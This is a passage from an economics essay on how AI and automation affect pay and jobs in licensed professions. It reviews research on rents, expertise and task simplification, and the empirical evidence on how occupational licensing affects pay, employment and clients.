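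The second method checked whether automation had moved people out of jobs that seemed to pay rents. It used four proxies to identify these jobs: pay differences between industries and occupations for similar workers, the pay cut people took after losing a job, how rarely workers moved to another employer, and how rarely they quit into unemployment. The last two suggest rents because people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. The implied values of ρ were 39%, 20%, 28% and 45%.

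High pay may also compensate for unpleasant work, and automating unpleasant work wastes nothing. Adjusting pay for job quality, using a 1977 survey of working conditions, lowered the first method's estimate from 37% to 28% and barely changed the two proxies based on pay. Industries that paid higher rents also automated more between 1987 and 2016, even within manufacturing. This is the most direct evidence that rents encourage automation.

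Automation accounts for 52% of the rise in pay inequality between the 500 groups. Lost rents make up 10 of those 52 percentage points, and automation's effects on labour demand make up the rest. Lost rents matter most for explaining why some people's pay fell outright. Men without a college degree earned 6.5% less in real terms in 2016 than in 1980. The model predicts a fall of 2.4% without lost rents and 8% with them. Within the affected groups, automation narrowed pay differences because it removed the better-paid jobs.

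In the model, about 60% of the loss from crowding spreads to other groups, because displaced workers compete for those groups' tasks. The loss of rents falls entirely on the people who used to earn them.

The cost savings from automation would on their own have raised productivity by 3% over the period. After subtracting lost rents, the increase is 0.3% at the central estimate of ρ and 1.3% if ρ is 20%, which gives the headline finding that lost rents offset 60% to 90% of the gains. If ρ were 50%, automation would have reduced productivity. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that machines cut costs by 30%. Acemoglu and Restrepo took that number from industrial robots and applied it to every technology because they lacked better data. In the formula above, a 60% saving would reduce the offset from 86% to 43%. AI that did a professional's work for a small fraction of the fee would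 leave a large net gain, though the professional would lose as much as if the saving were small.

### Does the argument extend to licensed professions?

None of this evidence is specific to licensed workers. The measures cover every kind of rent, and Dizikes describes the typical worker who loses out as someone without a college degree who earned more than most people with similar qualifications. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate ρ at 38% for groups with a college degree, close to the 32% for other groups. But the college estimate has a standard error of 34 percentage points, so it is compatible with no loss of rent.

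The timing is also a problem for this view, because between 60% and 80% of the rent loss occurred in the 1980s, decades before software could draft a contract. Acemoglu and Restrepo tentatively suggest that employers automated the highest-rent jobs first, which left less rent for later machines to remove. That reasoning may strengthen the case for expecting AI to reach the professions, because earlier machines could do little of a lawyer's or doctor's work and so may have left the rents there intact. Their data end in 2016, too early to test this.

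The model also assumes that pay in high-rent jobs does not adjust fully when a machine appears. In the example, the worker on $70,000 would be better off accepting $59,000 than losing the job, and the employer would then have no reason to buy the $60,000 machine. The rent would pass from worker to employer without waste. A union contract might prevent such a pay cut. But a licence usually limits who may do the work without fixing its price, so a lawyer facing a cheap substitute can lower their fee. Professionals could then lose much of their pay advantage while keeping their work.

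Many professionals own their practices and decide what to automate. Suppose an accountant working alone earns $70,000 and could earn $50,000 in another job. If she buys the $60,000 machine to do her work and takes the other job, she keeps $10,000 of her fees and earns $50,000, which leaves her $10,000 worse off. She will replace herself only if the machine costs less than $50,000, which is also the point at which society gains. Employed professionals don't have this choice. In a law firm, for example, the partners choose the software and junior lawyers lose the work. The argument therefore fits employed professionals better than owners, although owners would also have to cut their fees if rivals or clients could use the same machine.

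Employers also ignore the fact that part of a professional's pay repays training. The lawyer in the earlier example earns $160,000, could earn $100,000 in the next best job and has training costs of $35,000 a year, which leaves a rent of $25,000. An employer would replace this lawyer with software costing $120,000. If the lawyer has already qualified, society wastes $20,000 a year, because the lawyer's work elsewhere is worth only $100,000. If the software replaces a lawyer who has yet to train, society saves $15,000 a year, because it avoids the training and keeps that person's other work. The same software can therefore be worth adopting in place of training new lawyers even if replacing existing ones with it is wasteful. A qualified lawyer who is replaced loses $60,000 a year, more than twice the rent.

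The law may also forbid replacing the professional with a machine. In the model, a task the law reserves for people would be equivalent to one that no machine can do. A licence can therefore make automation more profitable and illegal at the same time. Employers can still automate the parts of the job that the law leaves open, such as a lawyer's research, or lobby to change the rule.

### The Susskinds' prediction

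Richard Susskind, who has written about technology and the law since the 1980s, and his son Daniel, an economist, go much further, and their argument does not rely on rents. In their 2015 book *The Future of the Professions*, they claim that in the long run "we will neither need nor want professionals" to work as they did in the twentieth century (quoted on tonybates.ca, 2016). Daniel Susskind predicted in RIBA Journal's *Will technology destroy or improve your job?* that the traditional professions "will be steadily dismantled".

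In *The Future of the Professions*, a later summary of their book, Susskind and Susskind (2018) explain the professions as a solution to the problem that nobody can know everything. Under what they call a grand bargain, society gave professionals exclusive rights to provide certain services in return for maintaining and applying the knowledge. The bargain suited a world in which expertise was stored in books and in people's heads. Software can now distribute expertise much more cheaply, while most people still cannot afford a first-rate professional. The Susskinds therefore see little reason for anyone to remain the gatekeeper.

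The Susskinds expect this to happen task by task. When firms break professional work into parts, many turn out to be routine enough for software or for people with less training. When the Susskinds presented this argument in 2017, almost 48 million Americans were already preparing their taxes online instead of using a traditional adviser. In the medium term they expect professionals to move into new roles, such as data scientist, rather than become unemployed, though they doubt that people used to old ways of working will adapt easily.

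Professionals often object that a machine cannot exercise judgement. The Susskinds call this the AI fallacy, the belief that a machine can match an expert only by copying how the expert thinks. They once held a version of it themselves. In 1988 they helped to build a program that told users whether it was too late to bring certain legal claims, using rules drawn from a leading expert's explanation of his reasoning. They assumed that machines could not take over skills that experts could not explain, such as a chess champion's intuition. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining up to 330 million moves a second. The Susskinds now argue that clients want judgement because they face uncertainty, so what matters is whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person. According to Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, Richard Susskind still argues that the need for human judgement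 will not stop AI from taking on most of a lawyer's role.

The long run that the Susskinds predict corresponds to the last row of the table, where the machine costs $5,000. At that price employers automate both jobs, whether or not the job pays a rent. Rents may determine which work is automated first, but the prediction requires only capable, cheap software and a law that allows its use. The Susskinds also focus on the gains to clients, including people who now go without advice because they cannot pay for it.

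Frank Pasquale, a law professor, criticised the book in *Automating the Professions*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books. He accused the Susskinds of quoting selectively from a study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which rated tax preparation as almost certain to be computerised but put the risk for lawyers below 4%. He also thought they treated the amount of legal work as fixed, although the number of paralegals had grown while software took over searching documents for lawsuits. His deeper objection was that professionals do more than deliver expertise. A doctor may have to choose between prolonging a patient's life and preserving its quality, and society insists that a person be responsible for such a decision.

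The low risk estimate for lawyers is out of date, because language models can now do much of the reading and drafting that seemed out of reach in 2015. The objection about responsibility does not depend on what machines can do, but it only supports keeping a person in charge of some decisions. It does not show that professionals must also do the related research and paperwork, which is much of what clients pay for.

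Even a sympathetic reviewer for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, found the Susskinds vague about how long the change would take and was still waiting for conclusive examples of technology displacing lawyers. The grand bargain may also be harder to revise than they suggest, because legislatures rarely repeal licensing requirements.

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, has instead predicted that AI may lead to a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who supervise it (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*). If the law reserved supervision for a small group, its members could keep or even increase their pay advantage, since each could approve far more work than a lawyer now produces. The main losers would be people who could no longer join the profession.

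Rents might also move to the owners of the software. The Susskinds warn that large technology companies could become the new gatekeepers of expertise. In the example, if a single company sold the machine and it cost $5,000 to run, the company could charge just under $50,000 for it and still replace both workers. Most of the gain would then go to the company, leaving little for employers or their clients.

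## The view that automation opens expert work to more people

Professionals could also lose their pay advantage if paralegals, nurses and others take over part of their work with AI's help. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), the MIT economist David Autor argues that this shift would benefit both clients and workers with less education. He offers this as "a claim about what is attainable" rather than a forecast.

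### Autor's case

Scarce expertise can raise pay substantially. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both make quick decisions that prevent fatal collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. A controller could work as a crossing guard without further training, but the reverse would take years of training.

In Autor's account, computers widened the pay gap between experts and other workers. Computers follow explicit rules cheaply, so they took over much of the work of typists, bookkeepers and production workers, who had earned middling pay for following procedures accurately. Doctors, lawyers and managers mostly exercise judgement in individual cases, which programmers could not reduce to rules. Cheap information made that judgement more valuable. Meanwhile, many people who would once have had clerical or factory jobs competed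 for low-paid work in cleaning, catering and security.

AI learns from examples instead of following written rules, so it can help with judgement. Autor therefore thinks it could reverse the effect of computers. AI could suggest options and warn of mistakes, so that people with some training could make decisions that only doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors make now. Workers without degrees would get better jobs, and clients would pay less. Autor cites estimates that, relative to household incomes, US prices rose by around 200% for healthcare and 600% for education over four decades.

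The argument assumes that the worker already has some relevant knowledge. Autor imagines an amateur replacing an old fuse box by following a YouTube video. If the box differs from the one in the video, the amateur risks a shock or a fire, while an electrician would know what to do. Similarly, an experienced medical worker might learn to use a new type of catheter with AI's guidance, but an untrained person would be in trouble as soon as something went wrong. Autor's argument therefore supports lowering entry requirements for some expert work, but not abolishing them.

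Whether automation opens expert work to more people also depends on the law. Autor's main precedent is the nurse practitioner, a US nurse with an additional master's degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Nurse practitioners could do this work only after nurses won changes to scope-of-practice rules.

Autor acknowledges the risk that AI could let anyone do expert work, in which case nobody would earn extra for it and most of the wealth would go to the owners of AI. He thinks that even in a better outcome, the people whose expertise AI makes obsolete are unlikely to be the ones whose expertise it makes valuable.

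### Experiments with less skilled workers

Autor supports the argument with experiments from 2023. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave ChatGPT to half of a group of marketers, consultants, managers and other professionals doing writing tasks. The people with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and the weakest writers improved most, producing work about as good as that of the median writer without ChatGPT. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer service agents whose software suggested replies. Productivity rose about 14%, and new agents reached in three months a level that had previously taken ten. In another experiment, programmers with an AI coding assistant finished a set task about 56% faster.

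In the writing and customer service studies, AI narrowed the gaps between people who already did the same kind of work. Nobody in these studies took over a task from a more highly qualified occupation, so the results are only indirect evidence that a paralegal with AI could replace a lawyer. The studies also measured output, and the price of good work may fall if many more people can produce it.

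Only one of Autor's examples comes from a licensed profession, and it is less encouraging. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI tool whose predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, yet the quality of their diagnoses did not improve. The radiologists often rejected the AI's predictions when it was confident and followed them when it was uncertain and their own predictions were better. Autor concludes that radiologists need training in how to use AI. But if specialists cannot tell when to trust it, people with less medical knowledge may find it harder. The result also supports letting the software work alone in some cases, which would not open the work to more people.

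All these experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. Better AI may help weaker workers more, but it also leaves them less to contribute.

### When losing tasks raises pay

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models who gains when machines take over part of a job. In this model, each task has a level of difficulty, and workers can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker in it must do all the tasks that machines do not. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter.

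Suppose task difficulty and workers' expertise both run from 0 to 1, expertise is spread evenly, and an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6. Only the 40% of workers with expertise of at least 0.6 can enter. If machines can do every task up to 0.3, workers in the occupation still need expertise of 0.6, but machines do half of their expert tasks, so the workers produce and earn more. Their pay keeps rising as machines advance towards 0.6. Once machines reach 0.6, only generic tasks that anyone can do remain. Employment then jumps as newcomers enter, and pay drops to the level of other work that requires no expertise.

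Pay rises at first partly because of the model's assumption that clients buy much more of a service when its price falls. In the model, automation always raises total output but always leaves some workers worse off.

Autor and Thompson illustrate the difference with two kinds of clerk, both of whom lost much of their routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping tasks and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking goods against specifications and computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

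| | Jobs in 1980 (millions) | Jobs in 2018 (millions) | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 | 1.11 | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 | 1.48 | $14.30 | $12.43 |

MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* reports that employment of accounting clerks fell by a third while their real hourly pay rose by nearly 40%. Employment of inventory clerks more than doubled, and their pay fell by 13%. Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less by 2018.

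### Measuring expertise in 303 occupations

Two occupations are weak evidence, because demand for them may have changed for other reasons, such as growth in warehousing. Autor and Thompson therefore compared 303 occupations, using the US Department of Labor's descriptions of their tasks in 1977 and 2018.

Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the words in task descriptions. Experts develop specialised words for things they discuss often, such as "elasticity" in economics. Such words are rare in ordinary text, and when they appear, the subject is easy to guess. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing on many subjects, so it is weaker evidence of expertise. They scored each word by how rare and how specialised it was in 60,000 samples of school and college reading, then averaged the scores for each task and each occupation. Because some rare words, such as "mop", describe simple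 things, they adjusted the scores using a list of 3,000 words that fourth-grade pupils know.

The measure is rough. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much per hour, and some executives score too low because the official descriptions of their work are vague. Still, the scores alone account for about a third of the variation in pay among occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018.

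The 1977 and 2018 databases describe the same task in different words, so Autor and Thompson used software that compares descriptions by meaning to find which tasks had disappeared. By 2018, for example, file clerks had stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computers.

An occupation whose expertise score rose by 0.1 standard deviations gained about 1.8% in pay and lost about 5% of its employment, relative to other occupations with the same change in the number of tasks. Separately, occupations that gained 10% more tasks had pay growth about 3% higher and employment growth about 14% higher. These effects are statistically clear but small. After allowing for the broad type of occupation and the number of tasks, changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the variation in pay growth.

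Changes in pay might also have altered an occupation's tasks, rather than the reverse, so Autor and Thompson used only the 1977 descriptions to calculate how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks, which computers do best. Relative pay fell in the occupations that would lose expertise and rose by a similar amount in those that would gain it. This is their strongest evidence that automation can raise or lower pay, depending on which tasks are automated. The corresponding result for employment is statistically significant only if they exclude four occupations that shrank sharply, such as telephone operators.

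The employment findings have another possible explanation. A firm that needs a fixed amount of bookkeeping will employ fewer clerks once each can do more, and Autor and Thompson accept that this could explain the decline in accounting clerks. Also, in their model an occupation's hardest task determines who can enter, but they measure the average difficulty of its tasks. Losing easy tasks raises that average without disqualifying anybody. The evidence that automating easy work shrinks the pool of qualified people is therefore weaker than the evidence that it raises pay.

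The study also cannot establish how far existing workers' pay fell when an occupation became easier. Average pay falls when less expert, lower-paid people join, even if no existing worker takes a cut. Autor and Thompson find signs of both pay cuts and new entrants lowering the average, but cannot reliably separate the two. The difference matters because only pay cuts harm existing workers.

### A licensed example: lawyers who write wills

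In Autor and Thompson's model, expertise is the only thing that keeps people out, so the barrier falls as soon as a machine can do the hardest task. A licence requirement remains until a legislature changes it. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a lawyer who writes wills does four tasks:

| Task | Training it needs |
|---|---|
| Collecting details of the family and its property | None |
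| Filling in standard clauses | A short course |
| Explaining the options and making sure the client signs freely | A paralegal's |
| Working out how tax and inheritance law apply | A lawyer's |

There are 10,000 such lawyers. Each writes 100 wills a year at $1,500 and earns $150,000 before office costs. Many people go without a will because of the price, and lawyers would sell another million wills for each $500 cut in price. AI costs almost nothing and halves the time a will takes, so each lawyer can write 200 a year.

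Suppose AI takes over the collecting and the standard clauses. Only lawyers can still do the legal analysis, so the same 10,000 lawyers write two million wills. To sell them all, they have to cut the price to $1,000, so each earns $200,000. The licence makes no difference, because the people it excludes could not do the analysis anyway. If clients wanted only 1.2 million wills, however cheap they became, 6,000 lawyers could write them all and the other 4,000 would need different work.

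Now suppose that AI can instead do the legal analysis reliably and people do the rest, which needs only a paralegal's training. If the law allows it, people with that training will write wills for $70,000 a year, a little more than the median paralegal earns. Competition lowers the price of a will to $350, clients buy 3.3 million wills, and 16,500 people write them. A lawyer who stays in this work earns $80,000 a year less than before.

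If the law still requires a lawyer, none of the new people can enter. The 10,000 lawyers again write two million wills at $1,000 each and earn $200,000 each, as they would if AI had taken over the easy tasks, but their extra pay is now for expertise that the software supplies.

| | Pay ($000) | People writing wills | Price of a will | Wills a year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 150 | 10,000 | $1,500 | 1.0 |
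| AI does the easy tasks, with or without a licence | 200 | 10,000 | $1,000 | 2.0 |
| AI does the legal analysis, no licence required | 70 | 16,500 | $350 | 3.3 |
| AI does the legal analysis, licence required | 200 | 10,000 | $1,000 | 2.0 |

Pay of $200,000 would probably not last, because other lawyers would start writing wills. If they could earn $150,000 elsewhere, they would keep doing so until pay fell back to that level, with 12,500 lawyers charging $750. Clients would still pay more than twice what they would without the requirement, and every new lawyer would still spend years learning to do what the software does. London's taxi drivers similarly still train for years to memorise the city's streets, although, as Autor points out, navigation apps have made that knowledge obsolete.

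The example also shows a problem for Autor's hope of rebuilding well-paid jobs. Without the licence requirement, clients gain most, while the new practitioners earn only about $7,000 a year more than a typical paralegal. Even that pay depends on AI leaving work that needs a paralegal's training. In Autor and Thompson's formal model, machines take over easier tasks before harder ones, so an occupation that loses its hardest task keeps only work that anyone can do. But Autor's hope depends on AI doing, or helping with, the hardest tasks while leaving the moderately difficult ones to people.

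### Estimates of the effect on pay

AI can also make a task easier without taking it over. Lukas Althoff of Stanford and Hugo Reichardt of CREi, an economics research centre in Barcelona, call this simplification. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (2026), they distinguish simplification from automation and from augmentation, which makes every worker faster by the same proportion.

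In their model, workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), and each task requires a level from 1 to 7 in each. Workers below the required level produce less, and the loss grows with the square of the shortfall. A worker one level short in one skill produces about 4% less at that task, and a worker two levels short produces about 16% less. If AI lowers the requirement by one level, the worker who was two levels short produces about 14% more, while a fully qualified worker gains nothing.

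Althoff and Reichardt estimated the effects of skill on pay from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. They then had several language models rate how far AI would speed up, take over or simplify each of 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI can do about 22% of tasks by itself, and the most common change in a skill requirement is a drop of one level.

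In that scenario average pay rises by 28% in the long run. The gains are largest for low-paid workers and almost zero at the 99th percentile. The ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24%, compared with 13% if progress is slow and 33% if it is rapid. Simplification causes this narrowing, and without it inequality would rise slightly. But simplification also lowers average pay by 3%, because people learn less when their tasks demand less of them. Augmentation raises average pay by 22% and automation raises it by 8%.

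This route to equality differs from the one in *Expertise*. Automating an occupation's hardest tasks also makes the job easier, but Althoff and Reichardt find that with AI this indirect effect is small. If they are right, software that helps others do legal work is a bigger threat to lawyers than software that does part of that work alone.

There is some evidence that simplification has begun. Althoff and Reichardt measured expertise in US job advertisements by a method similar to Autor and Thompson's. In the occupations they expect AI to simplify most, expertise showed no unusual trend before 2022 but has since fallen sharply relative to other occupations.

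The model has no licences or unemployment. Changing occupation costs a worker the equivalent of 29% of a year's pay, whatever the new occupation. That figure may be reasonable for a shop assistant who becomes a clerk, but a paralegal who wants to become a lawyer faces years of study. The estimates therefore apply to something close to a world without entry requirements, and probably overstate how far AI will narrow pay gaps where licences remain in force.

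Althoff and Reichardt point out that between 2016 and 2024 employment of radiologists grew by 23% and their pay by 30%, compared with 10% and 37% for all workers. Their model predicts a similar pattern for the wider group of health practitioners, because simplification brings more people into the work. But nobody without a medical licence could have become a radiologist in those years, so the figures are no sign that the work has opened to people with less training. Growing demand for scans is at least as plausible an explanation.

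### Whether experienced workers gain more

Surveys of AI use point the other way from the experiments, because more highly skilled workers have taken up AI faster. Althoff and Reichardt added this to their model as a cost of adoption. They estimated from 2024 American survey data that using AI costs the equivalent of 28% of output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22% for the quarter who learn fastest. With these costs, AI still reduces the ratio between high and low pay, by 15% instead of 24%, but average pay rises by only 0.3%, so lower-paid workers gain largely at the expense of better-paid ones. The costs should fall as AI tools improve and people get used to them, so the estimated rise in average pay is probably too low.

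Theory allows either result. In work by Ide and Talamàs that both pairs of economists discuss, AI that cannot work alone helps less skilled people solve hard problems and raises their relative pay. But their models also allow a technology such as AI to complement the most knowledgeable workers and lower the pay of the rest. The result may therefore depend largely on whether AI still needs a person to work with it. AI that can complete whole tasks is less favourable to beginners than the chat assistants and suggested replies of the 2023 experiments.

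Beginners may also lose some of their chance to become experts. Althoff and Reichardt cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI slowed the learning of new skills, and in their own model average skills fall, especially verbal and technical ones. A law graduate who uses AI to write a good contract on the first day may be a weaker lawyer after ten years than one who learned without it. Employers may also hire fewer beginners if software does the work that used to train them. Either change would make experienced professionals scarcer, so the pay of today's experts could rise even though AI helped novices more in the writing and customer service experiments.

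Yet high earners may not keep their advantage. Autor and Thompson cite research by Kogan and colleagues which found that new technology reduced the value of existing expertise, particularly for older and better-paid workers. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that verbal skill loses more of its value than any other skill, and that law graduates are among the university graduates who lose most relative to others.

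Because of licensing, these effects favour people who have already qualified. A newly qualified lawyer may gain more from AI than a partner with 30 years' experience, and both can use it to serve clients, but a paralegal with the same software is not allowed to advise clients independently. The experiments measure how much AI narrows the gap between novices and experts within an occupation, but licensing still keeps unqualified people from practising, however much the software could help them.

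## How much licences raise pay, restrict entry and improve service

Licences exclude many people, including paralegals who may not advise clients alone. Economists have tried to measure how many people licences exclude, how much licence holders gain, and whether clients get better service for the higher price. Their results bear on whether licences mainly create rents or mainly improve quality.

In recent American data, licensed workers earn about 30% more on average than unlicensed workers, but they are also older, better educated and more likely to belong to a union, so the gap does not show how much licences themselves raise pay. Even among workers who are alike in these respects, the more capable ones may be the ones who get licences. Many of the better studies therefore use the fact that some American states license an occupation and others do not.

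### States that license and states that do not

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used hundreds of differences in which occupations states license. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin does not, and Arizona licenses electricians but New Mexico does not. No list of state rules matches the job categories in government surveys, so they measured licensing by the share of workers in each occupation and state who reported having a government licence. Their household survey data covered about 625,000 workers in 483 occupations from 2015 to 2018. They tested whether an occupation paid more, or employed fewer people, in states where an unusually large share of its workers had licences, after allowing for general differences between states and between occupations. They left out occupations that every state licenses.

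Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised hourly pay by 15% and weekly hours by 3%, and reduced employment by 29%. The estimated fall in employment was around 25% in two checks, one using a different statistical method and the other a different survey. Workers in licensed occupations had about 0.4 more years of schooling and started work about 1.1 years later. The number of workers aged 25 or younger fell by almost half.

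Licensing might raise pay by attracting better workers rather than by making workers scarce. Kleiner and Soltas tested this by dividing people into four groups according to how often people with the same characteristics (age, sex, family and so on) change occupation. Frequent changers have less time to recover the cost of a licence, and their employment fell by 51%. Employment in the two most settled groups hardly changed, so licensing had little effect on which people in those groups did the work. Yet their pay rose by 10% to 15%, much as in the other two groups.

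The employment result is less secure than the pay result. When Kleiner and Soltas compared each occupation only with similar occupations in the same state, pay still rose by 14%, but the fall in employment shrank to 8% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Some licensed workers also report in the survey that they have no licence, which probably inflates all the estimates modestly. Nobody fully understands why some states license an occupation and others don't. If a state tends to license occupations that are already scarce and well paid there, some of the measured effect is due to scarcity rather than licensing.

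### From pay and employment to gains and losses

Kleiner and Soltas use changes in employment and total spending to infer who gained and who lost. Fewer people entered the occupation, which implies that higher pay did not fully make up for the cost of a licence and that entrants as a group lost. The model assumes that clients can replace one kind of labour with another fairly easily, so they spend less in total on work that has become worse value. Total spending fell, because pay and hours per worker together rose by less than employment fell, which implies that clients lost too.

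In numbers, the change in the occupation's surplus is

change in surplus = Δ*s*/σ + 0.6 × Δ*b*

Surplus here means what society would lose if the state banned the occupation. Δ*s* is the percentage change in employment, and Δ*b* is the percentage change in the total wage bill. σ measures how readily people change occupation for better pay, and Kleiner and Soltas set it at 3, based on other research. The 0.6 depends on how readily clients switch to other kinds of labour, also set at 3, and on how much longer people work when their pay rises.

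The welfare figures imply that employment falls by about 24%, which is close to the results of the two checks. Dividing that by 3 gives a loss to workers of about 8% of the surplus. The wage bill changes by roughly 15 + 3 − 24, or −6%, and multiplying that by 0.6 gives a loss to clients of about 3.5%. The combined loss is about 12% of the surplus, of which workers bear 70% and clients 30%.

The two assumed values matter a great deal for the split:

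| How readily workers change occupation (σ) | How readily clients switch | Workers' loss (% of surplus) | Clients' loss (% of surplus) | Total loss (%) | Workers' share of loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 11.6 | 70 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 16.2 | 3.5 | 19.7 | 82 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 54 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 8.1 | 14.1 | 22.2 | 37 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 85 |

Workers have a statistically significant loss in every row, but the clients' loss is not distinguishable from zero in any of them. The evidence that licensing makes workers worse off is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 70:30 split, which is often quoted in the literature as if it had been measured.

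In the central estimate, clients lose little because they value the work more when its practitioners are licensed. This offsets about 80% of the price increase, so a 15% rise in price leaves clients paying about 3% more for work of the same worth to them. For workers, higher pay covers only about 60% of the cost of the licence. A 15% pay rise therefore implies a cost of about a quarter of pay, including the risk that the worker moves to another state or occupation and the licence loses its value. Without that risk, the cost is about 11% of lifetime income, so a worker who qualifies and stays in the same state and occupation can come out ahead, while one who moves probably loses.

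Most of the licence premium in these occupations is therefore not rent. The rent goes to people whom the law exempted from the training and, to a lesser extent, to people who never move. An optician who qualified recently and then loses the premium because of cheap software is worse off than if the state had never required the training.

### Evidence from state borders

In a brief for the Cato Institute, Peter Blair and Bobby Chung estimated that licensing reduces the supply of labour to an occupation by 17% to 27%. One of their methods compares people on either side of a state line where only one state requires the licence. They share much the same local economy, so differences in demand are less likely to bias the estimate. The border comparison gave an effect two-thirds larger than an ordinary regression did. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because someone who crosses the line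 to avoid a licence is counted twice, as missing on one side and extra on the other. Even so, the range is close to the result Kleiner and Soltas got with a different method.

Licensing also affects workers in unlicensed jobs that require similar skills. Dodini (2023), in *The Spillover Effects of Labor Regulations on the Structure of Earnings*, grouped occupations by the skills they require and used state borders to measure how licensing some occupations in a group affected the others. Pay and employment both fell in the unlicensed occupations. According to one summary, the loss of pay in those occupations was larger than the gain in the licensed ones.

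Dodini (2024) found that pay and employment both fell in jobs similar to the licensed ones. This fits better with employers gaining power over wages than with people shut out of licensed jobs crowding into similar ones, which would lower pay but raise employment. In Dodini's example, an employer whose staff could once have quit to become barbers no longer needs to worry about that after the state requires a barber's licence, and can pay less. Some firms may also move to places with fewer rules.

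These results are in tension with Kleiner and Soltas's calculation that spillovers would be too small to matter. If licensing cut pay in similar jobs nearby, comparing licensed occupations with similar ones should have produced a larger pay effect than comparing them with all occupations, but the effect was slightly smaller. Dodini's study covers the workers spillovers are most likely to affect, so it is the better test of whether they exist. How much spillovers add to the total cost of licensing is less certain.

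Christos Makridis and Patrick McLaughlin measured how strict licensing rules are rather than whether they exist. For *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* (2024), they trained software on more than 600 regulatory documents to recognise licensing rules, then counted words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in each state's rules for each broad group of occupations from 2017 to 2022. In their working paper, 10% more of these restrictions was associated with 3.3% higher hourly pay and 4.4% lower employment. Their later summary of the research, *Occupational licensing stifles economic growth and labor market equity*, gives 2% higher pay and 4% lower employment.

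Neither version's estimates can hold for large changes in restrictions. Makridis and McLaughlin report that restrictions nearly tripled after 2019. At the working paper's rate, a tripling would raise pay in the affected occupations by more than 40% and cut employment by more than a third, which plainly did not happen. Much of the new text, some of it from the pandemic, probably changed little in practice. The occupational groups are also very broad (one covers all of construction and mining), so the study is better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

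### The study that found no effect on pay

The main dissent comes from the sociologist Beth Redbird. *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages, but does increase access* (Redbird, 2017) summarises her article on hundreds of occupations. She matched her own dataset of state licensing statutes to household survey data for 1983 to 2012, about 4.6 million observations. She found that licensing had no effect on pay and that employment in an occupation rose after states licensed it. More women and members of other historically disadvantaged groups also entered.

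Her explanation is that employers and practitioners already kept people out before licensing, through personal contacts, prejudice and unwritten standards, and that a licence replaces these barriers with published requirements that anyone can try to meet. She also thinks licensing makes pay differences within an occupation more rigid and widens the gap between men and women by limiting women's mobility.

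The economists Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018) wrote *A Response to "New Closed Shop"* for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours less regulation. They objected that Redbird's theory came after her results and does not explain why professional associations lobby so hard for licences. Her sample covers 50 states, 30 years and 462 occupations, with fewer than ten people in a typical combination of the three. It excludes the self-employed, including many doctors and dentists. It records whether a law covers an occupation, not whether each worker has a licence. Every state licenses engineers, for example, but most engineers work legally without a licence. To study employment, she used only occupations that some state had licensed after 1970, which in their view left her without a proper control group.

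The objection about counting unlicensed engineers as licensed is sound, because doing so pushes an estimate towards zero. Small groups make estimates noisy but do not bias them in an obvious direction when a regression pools millions of people. The complaint about the control group is weak, because states that have not licensed an occupation are a reasonable comparison for states that have, and Kleiner and Soltas also rely on occupations that only some states license. Kleiner and Timmons themselves later used the same survey, excluding the self-employed, and measured legal coverage, though only for occupations in which nearly everyone needs the licence.

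Timing may explain more of the disagreement. Redbird studies what happens after a state passes a licensing law, while Kleiner and Soltas compare states whose differences may have lasted for decades. New laws usually exempt people already in the occupation, so the supply of workers shrinks only gradually. Deyo and colleagues cite research on 13 occupations over 75 years in which pay rose with the number of years since licensing began. A study weighted towards recent laws could therefore find no effect on pay, even if pay rises later.

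States may license occupations that are already growing, which would explain the rise in employment. Or Redbird may be right that in some occupations a clear rule is easier to satisfy than an informal one. Blair and Chung's results offer her some support, since the fall in labour supply they found was large for white workers and small for Black workers. In Blair and Chung (2017), licences that people with felony convictions cannot obtain work as a signal, because an employer who sees one need not guess whether a Black applicant has a record. This narrows the racial pay gap among licensed workers but disadvantages people who do have a record.

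### The premium since 1983 and who receives it

Most studies of state differences don't cover the best-known professions, because every state licenses them. Bae, Kleiner and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality*, instead studied 22 occupations that every state licenses, including doctors, lawyers, teachers, nurses, electricians and barbers. They compared pay in these jobs with pay in all others from 1983 to 2019, allowing for age, sex, race, education and union membership.

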